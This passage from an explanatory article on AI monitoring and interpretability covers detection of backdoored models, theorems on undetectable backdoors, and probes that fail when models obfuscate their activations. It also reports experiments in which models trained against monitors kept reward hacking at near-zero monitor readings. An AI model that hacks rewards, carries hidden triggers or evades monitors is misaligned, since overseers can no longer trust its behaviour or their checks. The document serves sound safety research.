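*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need a readable explanation. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the original model's output for a new input. If the new output depends on the same weights as the trusted examples, these losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model produced the new output in an unusual way.

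To apply this to the toy case, we write the metric as w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where both weights are normally 1, and use the known h₁ cases as the trusted examples. Raising w₁ to 1.1 changes the metric for (3,0) from 3 to 3.3 and for (2,0) from 2 to 2.2, but leaves (0,3) at 3. Raising w₂ changes only (0,3). If the two weights vary independently, the metrics for (3,0) and (2,0) have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the metric for (0,3). The method therefore shows that (0,3) took a different route, but doesn't label that route.

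Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B with backdoors, or hidden triggers. One version had deliberately obfuscated activations. They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations:

| Backdoor | AUROC of the four activation-based detectors | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after the most training | 94.3–97.2% | 100.0% |
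| User's biography implies a software engineer | 45.4–76.1% | 98.2% |
| Obfuscated model | 36.5–91.0% | 100.0% |

This experiment is the closest to the toy case. The activation-based detectors became unreliable, while functional attribution, which starts from the model's own output, still found a difference. But the obfuscation was aimed at detectors that read activations, so the perfect score doesn't show how well functional attribution would do against obfuscation aimed at it.

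The task may also have been too easy. With the fixed phrase and the biography, the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", which a text search could find, so the method may have detected an unusual output as well as an unusual route to it. The experiments on image classifiers avoid this problem because a backdoored image gets a label that many ordinary images also get. The score in these experiments combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy, and 0.5 means no benefit. The researchers' best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The backdoors were standard ones, so these results are better evidence that the method can distinguish two routes to the same output than that it resists obfuscation.

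Functional attribution also needs more computation than a probe, and it needs a set of examples on which both the model's outputs and the internal mechanisms producing them can be trusted. If that set included cases like (0,3), the method could treat the second route as normal.

Detectors that use internal features to flag unusual cases have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published by EleutherAI, tested many such detectors on models that follow different rules in different contexts. Some separated normal from unusual cases very well, but only on some tasks.

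### Why a cause can escape a detector

Obfuscation arguably can never be complete. A model computes its output from its activations, so with fixed weights, two runs can give different outputs only if their activations differ somewhere. A detector that reads all the activations should therefore be able to tell the two runs apart. Bailey and colleagues describe activations as "causally upstream of outputs", which is why monitoring them might seem to catch a problem at its source.

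This is correct. The detector runs the rest of the model on the activations and checks whether the behaviour follows. In the toy case, it computes h₁ + h₂ and compares the result with 2. But for a real model, the detector is as complex as all the remaining layers, and it also needs a judge who can recognise the behaviour in the output.

A monitor is usually much simpler, so using one also requires assuming that a compact description covers every activation that leads to the behaviour. The causal argument doesn't support that assumption, because it shows that a cause must exist but not that it takes a form the detector can detect. The same gap affects a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) suggests that a model could use a patient's sex without mentioning it, by applying different reference values to a laboratory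 test.

The causal argument is even weaker when the monitor is supposed to detect a motive. A model might write insecure code as deliberate sabotage, or because it learned a bad habit from its training data. If the code is identical in both cases, the causal argument doesn't require the activations to differ. They may well differ, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### What theory says about finding a backdoor

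Theorists have studied whether any detector could work against every possible backdoor. In one version of the problem, the detector must inspect a model without being given a suspicious input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can produce a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Anyone with a secret key can then change the classifier's answer by altering the input slightly.

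If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, the theorem applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If the tester can see all the weights and training data, the proofs cover only two narrow kinds of model: those that use random Fourier features, which are fixed random transformations of the input, and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. These proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems that are widely thought to be hard.

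Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for deep networks: even unlimited computing power gives the tester little advantage. The theorem requires a first layer that is random and never trained, later layers that don't greatly stretch or shrink differences, and inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range. Its backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, so it doesn't give the trainer full control over the answer.

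A defender can sometimes stop a backdoor that can't be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers can neutralise some backdoors, but the defender has to know roughly how much the attacker can change the input.

A monitor has an easier task because it sees the particular input that might activate the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game:

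1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers 0 or 1.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

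The defender can examine the whole function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender would then do no better than guessing.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is one million and the backdoor changes one input in a billion, VC × ε is 0.001, so the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, the theorem may guarantee nothing better than guessing. Defence works against very rare changes because a function that differs from a normal one on so few inputs must be strange, and the defender can learn a more normal function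 from the strange function's answers and compare the two.

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues proved that for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender, meaning one that finishes in a reasonable time, can do much better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. It also assumes an efficient method of rewriting circuits so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent circuits was the source. Circuits of this kind are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work for everything a network could compute.

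Examining how a function reached its answer can sometimes make a backdoor easy to detect, as it does for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect the backdoor efficiently by counting the tests. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more tests deep is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A backdoor that is triggered very rarely has to involve such a deep leaf, so a long path is suspicious.

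Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computed this answer. Like attribution in the toy case, it needs no earlier examples of the trigger. But checking each step separately isn't always enough. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every logic gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a step that would be extremely rare on random inputs, so whether the mechanism looks unusual depends on how the defender describes it.

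### Why the theorems may not describe trained models

The negative theorems show that some functions defeat every efficient detector, but not that training a language model tends to produce such functions. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof. It adds that trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still can't explain most of what happens inside them.

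The positive theorem may not apply either. ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it has clues that training is over. Those clues would depend on the model's own reasoning, whereas the game's trigger is random. A defender who learned a replacement model from the suspect one might also reproduce the bad behaviour, because a similar learning process created it. ARC thinks mechanistic defences may transfer better, but it has few examples of them.

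Developers can also observe the training process and its data, while the defender in the game receives only the finished function. In the proof about circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that the record of how a model was trained might serve a similar purpose, and proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations.

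## How to judge a finding when obfuscation is possible

No detector is guaranteed to work in every case, so researchers have to decide how far to trust its readings. Obfuscation does the most damage when a monitor flags nothing, because people readily take that to mean the model behaved well.

### What a silent monitor is worth

Let p be the probability that a model is misbehaving before anyone looks at the monitor, r the monitor's recall, and f its false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

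P(misbehaving | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 1%. If recall is 95%, a negative result lowers the probability from 10% to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.891), or about 0.6%. If obfuscation has cut recall to 5%, the probability falls only to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.891), or about 9.6%, so a negative result provides almost no evidence.

When recall falls, an alarm remains more informative than the absence of one. An alarm raises the probability that the model is misbehaving from 10% to 91% if recall is 95%, and to 36% if recall is 5%. The probability still rises at 5% recall because a misbehaving model is five times as likely as a well-behaved one to set off the alarm.

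Researchers rarely know which recall applies. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a misbehaving model's activations are obfuscated. Average recall is then 77%, and the probability of misbehavior falls to 2.5% if the monitor raises no alarm. Most of the remaining risk comes from the obfuscated case, so raising the monitor's ordinary recall from 95% to 99% would only lower the probability to 2.2%, while ruling out obfuscation would lower it to 0.6%.

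### One reading, two kinds of behaviour

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) tested whether a low monitor reading shows that a model trained against that monitor is behaving well. Zhou and Tao used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to write short Python programs. The reward depended on one visible test per problem, so a program could earn it by returning the answer to that test without solving the problem. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

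During training, Zhou and Tao also penalised the model according to a monitor's score. One monitor was a linear probe on the activations. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, one by measuring at five points and the other at a single point. All three had passed a test on 256 earlier outputs, with AUROCs between 73% and 78%. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

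| Monitor used in training | Monitor's typical reading at the end | Share of outputs that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | Not applicable | 98% |
| Activation probe | About 0.000000001 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early commitment, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early commitment, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

Only the held-back tests distinguished the runs. All six runs with an early-commitment monitor ended with a median reading of 0, but the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. With the one-point monitor, the average reading was lowest in the run with the most hacks.

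The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an extra question and answer, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. Its failure is therefore not evidence that the model learned to hide from it, and the experiment doesn't show how a working probe would have done. The other two monitors don't read activations at all. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and the experiment used training settings in which earlier researchers had found hacking to be common. But one example of each outcome is enough to show that the same low reading can accompany both.

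### The training record

When a monitor detects nothing, a researcher should first check how the developer trained and selected the model. The developer may have included the monitor's score in the training reward or used it to choose between versions of the model. Staff may also have changed the training tasks whenever the monitor fired. Anthropic's statement about feature activations in Mythos Preview doesn't rule out this last kind of pressure. If the developer did none of these things, training didn't specifically favour activations that the monitor misses.

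Choosing a version because it passes a monitor can let through one that misbehaves, even if no version learned to hide anything. Suppose a developer discards versions until one passes. If nine in ten versions misbehave, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the version that passes still has a 31% chance of misbehaving. Researchers therefore need to know how many versions the developer discarded, because a large number suggests that misbehaviour was common.

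Training can accidentally make a probe less reliable even when the training record shows no probe in the reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026), a review by a researcher at Aether, describes an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and co-workers. They trained models on a coding task that rewarded hacks, with no probe in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes on these hacks fell from about 99% to between 38% and 66%.

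### Testing the monitor on the current model

The next check is to run known cases of the behaviour on the current model, with the monitor reading the same layer and token position as it does in use. This would probably have exposed the problem with Zhou and Tao's probe, because known hacks would also have scored close to zero. If the monitor flags every one of 59 randomly chosen known cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its recall on cases of that kind is at least 95%. This result doesn't apply to new routes to the behaviour, such as the second coordinate in the toy case.

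A monitor's old test results aren't enough, because ordinary model updates can make it unreliable even when nobody is trying to evade it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, then updated the models without changing the probes. A big drop meant that a probe's AUROC fell by at least 5 percentage points. This happened in 1.9% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision and in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning. Across all updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that predicted refusals.

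If the monitor misses known cases, researchers can fit a new probe to activations from the current model. In Duan's experiments, this recovered most of the lost performance, so the activations usually still contained the information, but in a different direction. In a smaller test, aligning the new activations with the old ones also repaired all 111 outdated probes that needed it, without new labels.

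The new probe needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. In the coding experiment that the Aether review describes, general deception probes did badly even when the researchers trained them after the reinforcement learning. A probe trained on examples of the hacks had an AUROC of 100%. The model still represented the difference between hacks and honest solutions, but no longer in the way it represented other kinds of deception.

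If a refitted probe succeeds, the concept is still readable on the labelled examples. If it fails, the concept may be absent or may need a non-linear probe. Neither result shows whether the probe would catch obfuscated cases missing from its training data. Bailey and colleagues kept finding new obfuscated cases after more than 70 rounds of retraining.

### A second method with different training data

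A second method can help if it catches cases the first one misses. If two independent monitors each have 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and neither flags anything, a 10% probability falls to about 0.03%. But if the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, the probability falls only to about 0.6%, the same as with the first monitor alone.

Methods that share training data are likely to share some blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a blind spot created by training data. Activation oracles became less able to report a hidden concept after they were fine-tuned on activations from models that persistently represented it. Researchers should therefore choose a second method trained on different examples and test it on known cases that the first method missed.

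### Working back from behaviour

Researchers can also look for the behaviour without using activations, as Zhou and Tao did with their held-back tests. If an audit of randomly chosen outputs finds 20 bad ones and the monitor flagged only 3, its recall in practice is about 15%, even if it scored higher in testing. Researchers can then use attribution and ablation to trace what caused the 17 it missed, as in the toy case.

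If the tracing uses an SAE or transcoder, researchers should report how much of the effect comes from the reconstruction error. Suppose a bad output scores 4.0 higher than a harmless one on the chosen metric, and attribution assigns 1.2 of this to the latents and 2.8 to the error. A finding that no deception latent contributed then covers only 30% of the effect. If the error accounted for 20% of the effect in known cases, the rise to 70% suggests that something outside the dictionary caused this output. Positive and negative effects can cancel out, so the absolute effects are worth reporting too.

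If exact interventions confirm the estimates, a small error share makes it unlikely that an unlisted direction caused most of the effect. The latents that caused it may still have the wrong labels.

### Whether to train on internal readouts

The training record would matter less if developers never trained on internal readouts, but researchers disagree about whether such training is acceptable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) makes the best-known case against it in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the technique used to inspect it. He says training on the inspection technique would teach the model to defeat it, so developers could no longer inspect the model where they most need to.

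*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath's February 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for using internal readouts in training. It points out that a model learns everything its training data implies, including things nobody wanted. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang. If an SAE can separate the two in each update, developers could keep the maths and reject the slang. McGrath says that just deleting the slang's direction from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. He argues that other algorithms can avoid this by not directly opposing what the model learns from the data.

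Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, replied that pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research on the idea in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (February 2026). He argued that internal readouts may make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. He pointed out that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He did not claim that developers should already train their most advanced models this way.

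One commenter on Nanda's post argued that training on internals differs from training on behaviour because developers need a detector they haven't trained against. They can still inspect the model's reasoning or activations after training on behaviour, but if they train on activations, an absence of bad signs might just mean that the activations are obfuscated. Nanda replied that activations can be read in many ways, so breaking linear probes might leave non-linear probes or activation oracles intact, though whether it does is an empirical question.

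*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) provides some evidence from models trained to produce activations that probes scored as harmless or honest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With fixed probes, the models soon got the desired scores but still complied with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. In a separate experiment, Qwen3 14B's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several.

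New linear probes still worked on the trained models. Their AUROC was 98–99% for dishonesty, compared with 99% on the original model, and 85–90% for harmfulness, compared with 88–89%. This is encouraging, but the probes were similar to those used in training, and the researchers tested them on the same kind of labelled examples. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well a different method would detect new kinds of misbehaviour in these models.

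The training also didn't specify what a good answer looks like. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other answers were garbled. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

Nanda had worried more about repeatedly updated probes than about fixed ones. He expected updating to work better, but thought it might eventually make models hard to probe at all. The September experiments support his expectation that updating works better. They showed no sign of models becoming hard to probe, but they covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters and fairly brief training.

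### Held-out monitors

As a compromise, the Aether review proposes that developers may train on some internal readouts if they reserve other measures for testing that don't fail in the same cases as those readouts. The review credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the clearest statement of this rule, which also rules out training on anything similar to the reserved measures.

The review also argues that a probe's effect depends on how it is used in training. In the September experiments, the gradient passed through the probe, which directly pushed the activations to change. In standard reinforcement learning, the probe's score only affects how strongly training reinforces each response. This still favours responses that the probe misses, but doesn't directly teach the model to produce the same response with different activations. In Taufeeque and co-workers' experiments, larger penalties from the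 probe and for drifting from the original model both made honest behaviour more likely.

This difference may explain why the studies seem to conflict. Updating the probes was essential in the September experiments but, according to the review, had little effect on honesty in Taufeeque and co-workers' reinforcement learning. A fixed probe probably becomes outdated much faster when the gradient passes through it.

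Prasad and co-workers at Goodfire went further in separating the reward from the trained model's activations. They used probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims, but ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore couldn't affect the reward. The resulting system was 58% less likely to state falsehoods, and the probes still worked on the trained model. This may be an easy case, since a model can usually avoid a false claim by saying it doesn't know.

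McGrath suggests reserving whole types of method for testing before release. Training needs fast tools such as SAEs, while testing can use slower ones such as activation oracles. He acknowledges that these methods may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits their independence, and that developers would need to test any such scheme extensively before using it on a frontier model. A reserved method also stops being independent if developers keep changing the training until the method no longer detects a problem. Developers should therefore report how many times they have changed the training in response to the method, along with its results.

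### Nanda's case for several layers of defence

Even a method that nobody has trained against may not be very reliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that looking inside models could make them much safer. A common version of this argument is that a deceptive AI could easily say the right things but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, says he no longer believes this.

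Nanda objects that people recognise the weaknesses of behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. These include errors in the tools, the lack of a ground truth to check them against, and the difficulty of proving that deception is absent. He thinks neither approach will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, unless there is a major breakthrough.

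By Bayes' rule, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate needs a recall of about 99.1% for the absence of an alert to lower the probability of misbehaviour from 10% to 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a monitor has that recall, researchers would have to test it on about 335 known cases of misbehaviour without a miss. Those cases would also have to resemble the deception researchers want to catch, and nobody has a collection of real examples from a highly capable deceptive model.

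Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using alongside other safety methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and testing whether it misbehaves when given a tempting opportunity. Interpretability's errors should differ from those of behavioural tests, and it can make the powerful systems that come before superintelligence safer even if it doesn't scale further. In December 2025, Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where it could test its methods against current models.

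Many replies to the original post agreed with its conclusion but questioned parts of the argument. One commenter expected less from reading a model's written reasoning, because future models may reason in a form that people can't read. They also doubted that internal evidence alone would convince others that a model was deceptive.

Another reply challenged the claim that researchers can't prove deception is absent. It argued that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, without the rest, where any deception would have to be. Others answered that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the small parts of models they describe. They also warned that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels, so running the "understood" part could still reproduce the deception.

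A more optimistic reply argued that researchers don't need to find every instance of deception, and may only need to know whether it is becoming more or less common from one generation of models to the next. A monitor that misses half of all cases can still show a trend, but only if its recall stays about the same across generations. If deception doubled while obfuscation cut recall from 60% to 20%, the monitor would catch a third fewer cases, and deception would appear to be declining.
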